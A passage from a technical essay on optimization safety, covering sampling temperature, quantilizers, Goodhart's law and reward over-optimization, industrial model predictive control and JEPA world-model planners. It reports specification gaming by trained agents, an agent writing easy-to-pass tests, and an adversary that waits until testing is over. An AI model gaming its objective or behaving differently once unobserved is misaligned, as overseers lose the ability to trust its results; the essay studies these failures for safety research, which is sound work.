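Sampling at β = 0.5 almost always avoids the bad candidate, but it returns something useless seven times out of eight. Whatever the value of β, the chance of a good answer never exceeds about one third. It peaks near β = 0.92, where the bad candidate is just as likely. If a larger scoring error gave the bad candidate an energy of −20, the system would draw it 66 percent of the time even at β = 0.5.

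The right temperature also depends on the scale of the energies. Doubling every energy has the same effect as doubling β, which in this example would raise the bad candidate's share from 1.3 to 47 percent. Dai and Du point out that separately trained energy functions have no common scale, so a designer who adds them together has to choose weights that act as inverse temperatures. A temperature that works for one version of a trained model may therefore be dangerous for the next, whereas minimization gives the same answer at any scale.

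Sampling can also be used to set how long a system searches. Malloy, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory*, use a model of human decisions to set the number of search steps for an Energy-Based Transformer. The probability of each option follows the same exponential rule, based on how well similar choices worked before.

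### Gradient descent with noise

A system can't compute Z if there are too many answers to list, as with images. *Langevin sampling* avoids this by adding noise to gradient descent. Each step is

new y = y − η × slope + √(2η/β) × ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first part moves towards lower energy, and the noise keeps the search from settling. As β grows, the noise vanishes and only gradient descent remains.

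For the square roots of 4, the energy was (y² − 4)². With a step size of 0.001 and β = 1, the slope moves an estimate of 1 to 1.012, while the noise typically shifts it by about 0.045 in either direction. A single step therefore looks almost random. But the slope keeps pushing the estimate toward 2, and after many steps it stays mostly between 1.8 and 2.2.

At this temperature, the noise seldom moves the search over the hill at 0 into the other valley. The top of the hill has an energy of 16, so at β = 1 it is about nine million times less likely than the bottom of either valley. A search that starts near 2 may never reach −2 in practice, although the Gibbs–Boltzmann distribution makes the two equally likely. At β = 0.1 the ratio falls to about 5 and the search crosses easily, but its answers become less precise.

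Langevin sampling produces the exact distribution only in the limit of tiny steps and a very long run. Dai and Du describe a correction that removes the error caused by the step size by sometimes rejecting a proposed move. Many training methods omit this correction and stop after a fixed number of steps. A safety estimate calculated from the Gibbs–Boltzmann formula may therefore not match the sampler's output.

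### How randomness weakens a penalty

Noise can also make a guardrail fail when it would work under minimization. In the earlier example, the task cost was (x − 5)², values above 3 were unsafe, and a linear penalty of weight 4 was just enough to put the minimum at 3. If the system instead samples x from the same total cost at β = 1, x exceeds 3 in 80 percent of samples. The cost is nearly flat just above 3, so samples often fall there.

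This falls to 41 percent with a weight of 10 and to about 4 percent with a weight of 100. No finite penalty removes the risk, because every answer with a finite energy has some probability of being drawn. A hard constraint does remove it, since the system can discard every value above 3 before it draws.

Sampling answers instead of always choosing the one with the lowest energy offers some protection against a wrong objective, but it gives up some of the protection that a correct objective would provide. A better method would limit how much the system can favour any one answer, however low its energy.

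### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed such a method when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. Her method, a *quantilizer*, starts from a trusted *base distribution*, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by the objective and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches full optimization.

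In the example, a quantilizer with q = 1% and a uniform base keeps the 100 candidates with the lowest energy, which are the bad one and 99 of the good ones. It therefore returns a good answer 99 percent of the time, which is far better than the result at any temperature. Because the quantilizer uses only the ranking, the result would be the same if the bad candidate's energy were −1,000,000.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple picked is very likely safe, even if nobody can guarantee that any particular apple is.

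To derive the guarantee, let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that a would do, which the objective leaves out.

1. The quantilizer never chooses actions outside the top fraction q.
2. It scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions so that they add up to 1. Since they added up to q before, each grows by a factor of 1/q. An action on the boundary, which may fall only partly inside the top fraction, grows by less.
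3. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as under the base.
4. Multiplying by h(a) and adding over all actions shows that the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base's expected harm.

With q = 1%, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the base's. In the example, the base picks the bad candidate once in 10,000 draws and the quantilizer picks it once in 100, so its expected harm reaches this limit.

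Taylor also proved that no other method can guarantee less harm for the same performance when only the average hidden harm under the base is known. Any method that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base has a worse guarantee, because all the harm might come from that action. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum discussion, this theorem is the important part of the work, since modern training methods already keep models close to a base in other ways.

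Those other ways don't necessarily give the same protection. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers systems that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of task reward and similarity to human behaviour. When there are very many actions, each has almost no probability under the base, so there is no limit on the harm from always choosing one of them. In the 10,000-candidate example, every candidate is equally typical, so a system with a bonus for typical behaviour would still choose the bad one.

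### When the bound is useless

The bound multiplies the base's harm, so it guarantees little if the base is already dangerous. If people acting normally cause a disaster one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 1% might cause a disaster in one of every ten decisions, and with q = 0.1% the bound allows a disaster in every decision.

The bound also fails if the objective leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose the base consists of 100 equally likely actions, one with a hidden harm of 1,000 and another with a hidden benefit of 1,000. These cancel, so the average hidden harm is zero, and so is the bound of 100 times that average. But if the objective ranks the harmful action first, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses it every time. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the base gives any guarantee.

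*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Recordings of people's actions could supply one, but a network trained on them only approximates it. If the network makes a harmful action ten times as likely as it was among people, the permitted harm from that action also grows tenfold.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which a simple objective misses what the designer wants:

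- In *Mountain Car*, the objective rewards being far to the right, but the designer wants the car to reach the finish quickly.
- In *Hopper*, the objective rewards a robot for leaning forward, but the designer wants it to stay up and travel.
- In *Video Pinball*, the objective is the game's score, but the designer doesn't want the system to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely.

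The quantilizers in this study were networks trained to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Agents trained to maximize the simple objective exploited it in all three tasks. One stayed on the hill on the right instead of driving to the finish, and another leaned forward until it fell over. In every task, the quantilizers did what the designer wanted better than these agents did.

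Only the strictest quantilizer in Hopper, with q = 1%, clearly beat a network that simply imitated all the demonstrations. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network, even though Video Pinball was the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee. These results support limiting optimization, but they give little reason to optimize at all when good demonstrations are available.

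### Choosing the best of n

A simpler method is to draw n candidates from the base and keep the one with the best score. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this *best-of-n* selection as almost as good as a quantilizer. For the 10,000 candidates, with independent draws, the results are as follows:

| Method | Good | Bad | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
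| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Best of 100 | 62.8% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| Best of 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | less than 0.01% |
| Best of 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0% |

Best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q. The chosen candidate is one of the n draws, so its harm can't exceed their total harm, which is on average n times the harm of a single draw from the base. Best-of-100 therefore carries about the same risk as the quantilizer with q = 1%, but it finds a good answer less often because sometimes none of the 100 draws is good.

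Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by how far selection moves a system from its base, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers the system now gives. The quantilizer with q = 1% makes every answer it can give 100 times as likely, so its divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6.

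For best-of-n, give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of base draws that it beats. If no two candidates tie, the best of n draws has a rank below u with probability uⁿ. A candidate at rank u is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as under the base. The average logarithm of this ratio is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u, which is −1/n for the best of n draws. The divergence is

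log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives about 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000, and ties make the divergence smaller. The divergence grows more slowly than the bound on harm, which grows in proportion to n. In the example, going from 100 draws to 10,000 slightly more than doubles the formula's value but raises the chance of getting the bad candidate from 1 to 63 percent, so a modest divergence doesn't prove that the risk is modest.

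### When a measure becomes a target

The bad candidate illustrates *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The objective in the example is a decent guide to candidates drawn at random, since 100 of the 101 that score well are good, but it becomes a very poor one when the system selects only for the lowest energy.

Language models provide the best-known evidence. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a reward model learns from people's judgements to score answers, and a language model is then trained further to earn high scores. Developers add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Dai and Du show that the ideal result of this training is also an energy-based model. It gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the weight of the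 penalty. This is a Gibbs–Boltzmann distribution with the original model as the base, −r as the energy and λ as the temperature.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as this pressure grows. They found that the model's true performance began to fall if the divergence grew too large, an effect they called *over-optimization*, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The finding suggested that a small enough divergence would keep a model in the range where its reward model is reliable.

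Kwa and colleagues prove that this isn't always so. The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, suppose the original model gives an answer whose reward is too high by more than t with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A model that instead produces them once in 100 answers raises the average reward by at least 10, while its divergence from the original model is only about 0.08.

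The effect is more extreme with larger errors. If the model gives an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. The other 99,999 answers haven't changed, so the model looks almost identical to the original, and its answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

If the errors were instead light-tailed, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same increase in reward would need a divergence of about 10 for large errors, so the penalty would discourage it. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty eventually raises quality above any given level.

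Kwa and colleagues find that the problem also arises without a divergence penalty, in a system that draws at random from all answers above a reward threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average quality of the system's answers returns to that of the base as the threshold rises, because extreme scores almost always come from extreme errors rather than exceptional quality. The quantilizer's bound still holds, but it only limits harm and doesn't guarantee any benefit.

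Limiting the score itself can help. If the objective in the 10,000-candidate example couldn't go below −5, sampling at β = 2 would return the bad candidate 1 percent of the time instead of 99.5 percent, and a good one 98.6 percent of the time. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a limit can distort an objective whose true values are extreme. For instance, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

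To find out how heavy the tails are in practice, they scored 16,000 answers from a language model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal, and a normal distribution is light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense also found nothing worth exploiting. A model that used the best result in 1 percent of its answers would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of over 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

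Light tails alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw performance fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors depend on an answer's quality, because the features that wrongly raise the model's scores are also ones people dislike. Even if its errors average zero, a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers accurately but makes large errors on mediocre ones will give its highest scores to mediocre answers.

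The Energy-Based Transformer showed signs of the same problem in 2025, when extra candidates hardly helped a version trained on little text. Training on more text reduced the problem, which suggests that better objectives can withstand more optimization, though it doesn't show how much more.

Testing a system under weak optimization may miss the worst failures. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law that tend to appear in turn as optimization becomes stronger. In the first, *regressional*, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. In the last, *adversarial*, an adversary exploits the measure. The adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over, and one that arises from the system's own optimization won't appear until that optimization is powerful enough.

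### Repeated draws

A 1 percent chance of returning the bad candidate becomes large over many decisions. Over 100 independent draws, the quantilizer has a 63 percent chance of returning it at least once, and sampling at β = 0.5 has a 73 percent chance. If the bad candidate causes irreversible harm, a system that makes thousands of decisions a day can't rely on either method.

Rare failures are also hard to find. A minimizer returns the bad candidate on the first test, so an engineer can correct that candidate's score. The quantilizer has a 37 percent chance of not returning it in 100 tests. Engineers who plan to deploy a sampler should therefore also run a minimizer in simulation, to see which answers score best under the objective.

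The bound can weaken much faster if harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and people take each one independently 10 percent of the time. People would cause the disaster once in ten billion sequences. A quantilizer with q = 10% that decides each step separately could cause it every time, because it can make each action up to ten times as likely as it is for people.

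One solution is to apply the quantilizer to whole plans, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops another version for repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing it. But it assumes that the hidden costs of different decisions are independent, so it doesn't cover disasters like this one.

### The price of holding back

A quantilizer can't be much more capable than its base without giving up its guarantee. Suppose one in a million of the plans people might propose would cure a disease. A quantilizer with q = 1% will choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. To choose one reliably, it needs a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows up to a million times the base's harm. This isn't a problem for ordinary tasks, which people already do well fairly often.

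Sampling from a trusted base is safer than minimization when the objective is a trained network and nobody can list the bad answers to which it wrongly gives low energy. In a refinery controller whose objective engineers wrote and checked, sampling mostly adds noise. A designer can combine both by excluding every answer that breaks a hard constraint and then sampling from the best of the rest. This enforces the known limits and restricts how far the system can exploit unknown errors in the objective.

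*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, argues that weaker optimization in general restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless part, and that the added safety probably wouldn't be worth the lost performance. This argument is strongest for difficult tasks where typical human actions rarely succeed, and weaker where a mistake would do far more harm than a mediocre answer.

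According to the report, a more promising approach is to limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking. It cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who did not train language-model agents on outcomes beyond a short horizon and instead used approval of each step to account for longer-term effects. This avoided exploits that take several steps to set up, including in a programming task where the agent writes tests before it writes the code. In that task, an agent rewarded for the final result could increase its reward by writing tests that are easy to pass. But a short horizon doesn't protect against errors that are rewarded immediately, such as choosing the bad candidate among the 10,000, which takes only one step.

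## The record of model predictive control in industry

Model predictive control has run industrial plants for about fifty years, the longest record of any method in which a machine searches for the action that minimizes an explicit objective. Researchers have tried quantilizers and learned safety filters mostly in simulations and laboratories.

### How refineries came to use it

In the 1960s, control theorists could already compute optimal moves with Rudolf Kalman's method, which minimized a quadratic cost over an infinite horizon. Aerospace engineers soon adopted it, but refineries mostly did not. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, explain that the theory generally left out limits on temperatures, flows and valves, even though a process unit is often most profitable when it runs at several limits at once. Many plant engineers also either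 had never learned the method or thought it was impractical.

Two industrial groups then developed methods independently. Engineers at Shell Oil first used Dynamic Matrix Control in 1973, and Charles Cutler and B. L. Ramaker presented it publicly in 1979. In France, Jacques Richalet and his colleagues described a similar method in 1976, with software called IDCOM, short for "identification and command".

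Shell's world model was a list of numbers taken from a test. In such a test, opening a fuel valve by 1 percent might raise a furnace's temperature by 1 degree after one minute, 1.6 after two and 2 after three, where it stays. If the controller opens the valve by 1 percent and then by another 1 percent a minute later, the model adds the two responses and predicts a rise of 2.6 degrees two minutes after the first move and 3.6 after three. The controller's objective penalized large moves and distance from the target.

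Richalet's group reported gains of $150,000 a year from a distillation column in a refinery and $220,000 a year in energy savings from two columns in a plastics plant. The earliest controllers handled limits on process variables in improvised ways, but in 1983 Shell's engineers presented a version that included those limits as explicit constraints in the optimization problem.

Most of the stability theory for controllers with constraints came later, largely in the 1990s. Qin and Badgwell found that no commercial product made full use of it, and that practitioners did not consider stability a serious problem. They were more concerned with which variables to control and when a model was good enough. Because most of these controllers ran without the stability guarantees, the industrial record is poor evidence for the theorems.

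### How many controllers there are

Vendors surveyed by Qin and Badgwell reported more than 4,600 applications installed by the end of 1999, over twice the number in the pair's survey five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67 percent of the applications that the vendors classified. Only 93 used nonlinear models.

The vendors decided what counted as one application, so it could be a controller for an entire chemical plant or an engine controller installed in thousands of cars. The total leaves out controllers that licensees such as ExxonMobil and DuPont installed themselves, and software that companies such as Eastman Chemical developed for their own use. It also doesn't show how many of the controllers were still running. The survey invited only vendors with documented successes.

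*Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 opinion poll of the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control, which 66 of its 77 members answered. Of those 66, 62 percent said model predictive control had a high impact in practice, compared with 91 percent for the much simpler *PID controller*. A PID controller adjusts a valve according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Robust, adaptive and nonlinear control, which have more academic prestige, all scored below 30 percent.

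Adoption is still uneven. In a conference talk, *Model Predictive Control for Industrial Control Systems at CERN*, Schofield (2025) said the particle physics laboratory had not yet widely adopted the method and still relied mainly on classical control. New installations often resemble the old ones. *Optimization of Continuous Steel Annealing Operations Using Model Predictive Control*, for example, describes work at Tata Steel in India on a furnace whose temperature changes slowly and responds after long delays.

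### The layers of a plant

A predictive controller in a refinery seldom moves a valve directly. Qin and Badgwell describe a hierarchy in which each layer sets targets for the one below:

| Layer | How often it acts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-wide optimizer | Every day | Finds the most profitable steady operation for the whole plant |
| Unit optimizer | Every hour | Does the same for one unit in more detail |
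| Predictive controller | Every minute | Moves the unit towards its targets and keeps it within limits |
| Basic regulators, usually PID | Every second | Hold each flow, pressure, temperature and level at its target |

Much of the profit from predictive control comes from operating closer to the limits. Suppose a reactor must stay below 400 degrees. If its temperature varies by 10 degrees in either direction, the operators have to aim for 390. If a predictive controller reduces the variation to 3 degrees, they can aim for 397 and make more product. Richalet's group used this argument to justify the method economically. Better control doesn't necessarily make a plant safer, because the owner can move the target closer to the limit.

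The control layers below the predictive controller can run without it. Plant designers build the basic regulators together with the plant, and engineers often add the predictive controller years later, sometimes on a computer with less protection against faults. Operators can switch it off. In two of the leading products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, the controller also switched itself off immediately if it lost a measurement that engineers had marked as critical. If it lost a less important one, it kept running and used the model's prediction instead.

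A *safety instrumented system* protects against explosions and toxic releases. It is physically and administratively separate from the controllers. For example, it might cut off a furnace's fuel when the pressure passes a fixed value. It doesn't need predictions or the controller's objective, so an error in the predictive controller's model or objective doesn't disable it.

### Testing the model and ranking the limits

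Before building the model, engineers choose which quantities to control, which to adjust and which disturbances to measure. They repair faulty instruments and retune the basic regulators. They then run a plant test, which continues day and night and can last 5 to 15 days. In a typical test, they change each adjustable input 8 to 15 times, by enough to distinguish the effect clearly from noise, and record how the plant responds. Operators may step in to prevent a dangerous situation.

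Software fits a model to the recordings. The engineers simulate the controller with this model, check how it reacts when it breaks a major limit, and add errors to the model to see how much the controller tolerates. Next they connect it to the plant without letting it act and compare its predictions with what happens. They give it control only after this comparison, and then adjust the tuning.

Simulation can't cover every combination of limits that might affect the best plan. Robust control lets engineers design for a known range of model errors, but it has had little influence on commercial products. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) that most of this theory was still unavailable to practitioners, even though the software practitioners used by then estimated how uncertain each model was.

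Engineers also have to decide which limits the controller should relax when it can't satisfy them all. Limits on its moves are usually hard, since it can always keep a valve within its range. Limits on the results, such as temperatures and purities, are usually soft, because a large disturbance may make a violation unavoidable.

With penalties alone, the controller tends to break every limit to some extent, by amounts that depend on the weights, although some limits matter far more than others. In the late 1980s, vendors therefore began to sell controllers that rank them. One product that Qin and Badgwell describe works through the ranking when it sets its targets:

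1. It finds the best achievable result for the quantities with the highest priority.
2. It fixes that result as a constraint.
3. It optimizes the next group without changing what it has fixed, and continues down the list.

If pressure ranks above purity and purity above output, no gain in output can justify worse pressure. LeCun's design uses a weighted sum of costs, in which a large enough improvement in one cost can outweigh a worse result in another, so it would have to deal with a problem that led plant engineers to look for alternatives to weighted sums. Qin and Badgwell expected future controllers to use several objective functions, because a single one could rarely express everything that engineers wanted.

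### How installed controllers fail

The most persistent problem is that the model goes out of date as the plant changes. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) lists the usual causes as different feedstock, worn equipment and instruments, and new operating conditions. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in Japan in which 33 percent of users said that dealing with deteriorating performance was a major problem.

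Some of the measurements also depend on models. A plant may test the composition of its product in a laboratory only occasionally, and estimate it between tests from temperatures and pressures. According to *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), the Japanese survey found that the most pressing problem with these *inferential sensors* was maintenance rather than accuracy. If an estimate drifts, the controller can keep the estimated purity on target while the real product fails its specification. Most of the MPC products in Qin and Badgwell's survey detected only complete sensor failures, not plausible but wrong values.

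To correct a model, engineers usually have to disturb the plant again. At a Saudi Aramco refinery, software changed seven inputs at once while the controller kept running, which shortened the test to about four days. The software could then estimate new models and load them automatically, but Forbes and colleagues insist that engineers first work out what has changed in the plant, because otherwise they can't support the updated controller. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) presents a method for automating more of this work. It detects worse performance statistically and responds to it, but its three experiments used a simulated heating network.

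Other controllers work well but are sometimes switched off. Forbes and colleagues describe operators who turn off the controller whenever they don't understand a move, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. In their example, a paper machine uses two steam pressures to control moisture at two points. After a disturbance, one steam pressure reaches its upper limit, so the controller can no longer bring both moisture readings back to target. It lets the first reading fall below target to bring the second closer. This is the right compromise under the controller's objective, but it looks like an overreaction to someone accustomed to separate regulators.

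Companies track the share of time that a controller is in use, called its *service factor*. Forbes and colleagues list it among the standard indicators but publish no values, so it is hard to tell how often controllers go unused. Saudi Aramco, which had over 100 of these controllers, saw clearly better use at sites where operators had received basic training and talked regularly with the engineers.

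The economic calculation can also cause problems. Qin and Badgwell report that the targets it sets can keep jumping between corners of the permitted region. Suppose two feeds, a and b, earn the same profit per tonne and share a cooling system, with the limit g × a + b ≤ 10. If the model estimates g at 0.99, the most profitable plan is 10.1 tonnes of a and none of b. If noise moves the estimate to 1.01, the best plan is 10 tonnes of b and none of a. A 2 percent change in g reverses the entire plan for a gain of about 1 percent. Engineers can smooth the measurements or penalize changes in the targets, but both make the controller slower to correct real disturbances.

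A controller can also have two goals that are almost impossible to pursue separately. In one simulation of a refinery's catalytic cracker, an oxygen sensor failed, leaving the controller with two temperatures that responded to its moves in nearly the same way. Correcting small errors then required huge adjustments, so the controller moved its inputs erratically. A supervisory program prevented this by removing the less important temperature from the controller's goals.

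None of these problems involved a controller with a hidden objective. Except where operators switched controllers off, the problems arose because a controller optimized its written objective using a wrong model or a wrong reading, or had goals it couldn't all meet.

### Buildings, data centres and rockets

ETH Zurich and Siemens ran a predictive controller in an occupied Swiss office building for seven months. It controlled the blinds, the ventilation, and pipes that heat and cool the building's concrete structure. The system worked reliably and kept the offices comfortable. In simulations, it used about 17 percent less non-renewable energy than the existing control rules. But the researchers concluded that, with the tools then available, lower running costs alone would not repay the initial investment in similar buildings.

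Part of that investment goes into building a model, which a machine can sometimes learn itself. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, let a system make small random changes, within preset safe ranges, to the fans and water valves that cool a large server floor. The system learned a linear model in a few hours, and the resulting controller kept conditions safe and cost less to run than the existing PID controllers. People still wrote its objective and set the limits on its exploration, and it only had to predict a few kinds of temperature and pressure.

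Conditions change much faster for a falling rocket than in an office or on a server floor. *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* (2016), by the SpaceX engineer Lars Blackmore, describes rockets that compute their landing paths on board in a fraction of a second. SpaceX has since landed its Falcon boosters hundreds of times. Run-time optimization can therefore work on fast systems if the physics is well known and engineers can put the problem in a form that a solver handles reliably. Returning boosters also carry no people and land in areas cleared for them.

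Samad and colleagues note that commercial aircraft still fly with PID controllers whose settings vary with flight conditions, at least partly because certifying a new control method takes a long time.

### How strong the precedent is

The industrial record supports the four parts of the safety claim to different degrees. It best supports the claim that the objective can be changed, since operators routinely enter new targets and limits, and the controller uses them at its next calculation. Adjusting the objective's weights is harder. In an example from Forbes and colleagues, the penalty on moves had to change by a factor of ten before the controller behaved noticeably differently, so engineers find a good value largely by trial and error.

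People can also read the objective, but the operators at the paper machine could have read every target, limit and weight and still misjudged a correct move. Plants accept some loss of performance to make their controllers easier to understand. Many engineers prefer models that describe each response with only three numbers (its size, delay and speed) because non-specialists can check whether these are plausible. Some also divide a large controller into several small ones, which they can judge and switch off separately.

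The settings of a model predictive controller do not fully specify its objective. Other layers of the control system choose its targets, and the set of quantities it controls can change from minute to minute as sensors fail or valves reach their limits. Some products also save computing time by cutting moves back to the limit instead of finding the true minimum of the objective. Enforcement of limits is the weakest part, because limits on temperatures and purities are usually soft, meaning the controller can violate them at a penalty, and a separate system provides the final protection.

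The objectives that have worked for decades are also narrow. The largest controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey had 603 outputs and 283 inputs, but each was a specific quantity that an engineer had listed. A general-purpose assistant's objective would need to penalize deception or injury, and no gauge measures either. The assistant's model would have to cover untested situations, whereas engineers don't expect a model fitted to plant data to be accurate outside the range of the tests. The assistant might also have no equivalent of the basic regulators to take over when someone switches it off.

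Plants can also afford to maintain each controller individually. Samad and colleagues point out that engineers design each process controller for one site, where a reactor's output may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, easily enough to pay an engineer to look after the controller. Cars and medical implants run the same software in thousands of copies, so a mistake can require a recall. A general-purpose AI system would also run in many copies, but each copy would face different tasks.

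AMI Labs plans to begin with process control, where many of the conditions that made the earlier controllers manageable would still hold. Success there would show that a learned world model can replace an engineer's model in a plant that has its own regulators, operators and shutdown system. It would provide much less evidence about how an agent would behave without them.

Even for refineries, the surveys can't show how much the optimizer itself contributes to safety, because they cover installations and opinions about impact, not accidents. Measuring this would require comparing accident rates at similar plants with and without predictive control, all with the same kind of shutdown system. The comparison would also have to account for how close to their limits the plants operate, since owners often install these controllers to run closer to those limits.

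## Experiments on planners that use learned world models

A refinery controller uses a model that engineers fitted and checked to predict a list of quantities they chose. A robot that works from a camera has no such list, so researchers train a network to predict how the robot's actions will change the scene, and a planner searches through those predictions. Many of the experiments use joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the type of world model LeCun proposed, and he co-wrote several of the papers. These experiments are the closest thing to a test of his design, although the systems lack its configurator and fixed safety costs.

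### Planning towards a picture

The user usually sets the goal with a picture, such as a photograph of a cup on the right-hand side of a table. The system then works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into two lists of numbers, their representations.
2. The planner proposes a series of actions.
3. The world model predicts the representation that would follow from each action in turn.
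4. The cost is the distance between the last predicted representation and that of the goal.
5. The planner adjusts the actions to lower the cost, repeating steps 3 and 4 each time.
6. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new image and starts again.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) plans by minimizing the squared distance ‖ẑ − z‖² between the representations of the predicted outcome, ẑ, and the goal, z. If the goal were (2, 2) and the prediction (1, 4), the squared distance would be 1 + 4 = 5. The actual representations have 192 numbers instead of two.

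For step 5, most of these planners use the *cross-entropy method*, which needs only the cost of each plan and not its slope. In LeWorldModel it runs like this:

1. Give every number in the plan a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw 300 plans from these curves.
3. Compute the cost of each plan with the world model.
4. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest cost, called the *elites*.
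5. Replace the mean and spread of each curve with those of the elites.
6. Return to step 2. After 10 or 30 rounds, depending on the task, use the means as the plan.

Suppose the plan is a single number and the planner minimizes its squared distance from a target. If the target is 2, the elites of the first round average about 1.7, and the search soon settles at 2. If the target is 5, the elites average about 1.8, 2.5 and 2.8 in the first three rounds, but the curve's spread shrinks from 1 to 0.4, 0.17 and 0.07, so the search stops near 3. A planner can therefore fail even if its predictions are perfect. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) cites a study in which the cross-entropy method failed this way when its budget was limited.

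The alternative is gradient descent on the actions. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared the two on simulated and real robot data. Gradient descent did well when the robot could move straight towards the goal, but it got stuck in mazes, where the robot first has to move away from it. The cross-entropy method with the squared distance worked best overall.

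### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested a planner of this kind on real robots. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The video included failed attempts and had no labels for task or success. They called the resulting world model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

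The researchers ran it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a trained policy that takes the camera image and the goal picture and returns movements without a search.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
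| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but people did part of the planning. For the last two tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures as goals, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. The system pursued the first for four steps, the second for ten, and then the final picture for four. It planned only one action ahead and took 16 seconds to compute each action, so the 18 actions took about five minutes to compute. The same kind of search with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place.

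The comparison with Octo doesn't isolate the effect of searching, because the two systems were also trained differently. Octo learned to imitate recorded movements, and its original training included over a million robot recordings, while V-JEPA 2-AC benefited from a huge amount of ordinary video. Octo is also not the strongest trained policy. Terver and colleagues write that trained policies that take images and language as input, such as the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, have the best results in robot manipulation.

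Assran and colleagues list three limitations. First, the predictions depend on the camera's position, and the team tried several positions by hand before choosing one. Second, errors accumulate over longer plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Third, users may find it more natural to describe a goal in words than to supply a picture of it. In one reaching test, the planner's objective was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one. This error matters little when the robot takes a new camera image after every movement, but a robot that carried out a long plan without new images would end up in the wrong place.

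### Better planners and trained proposals

LeWorldModel, a world model with only 15 million weights, trains on one GPU in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier planner built on a large image encoder. Maes and colleagues report that it beat DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm, but did slightly worse at moving a cube. It also did worse at steering a dot through a door between two rooms, the simplest task.

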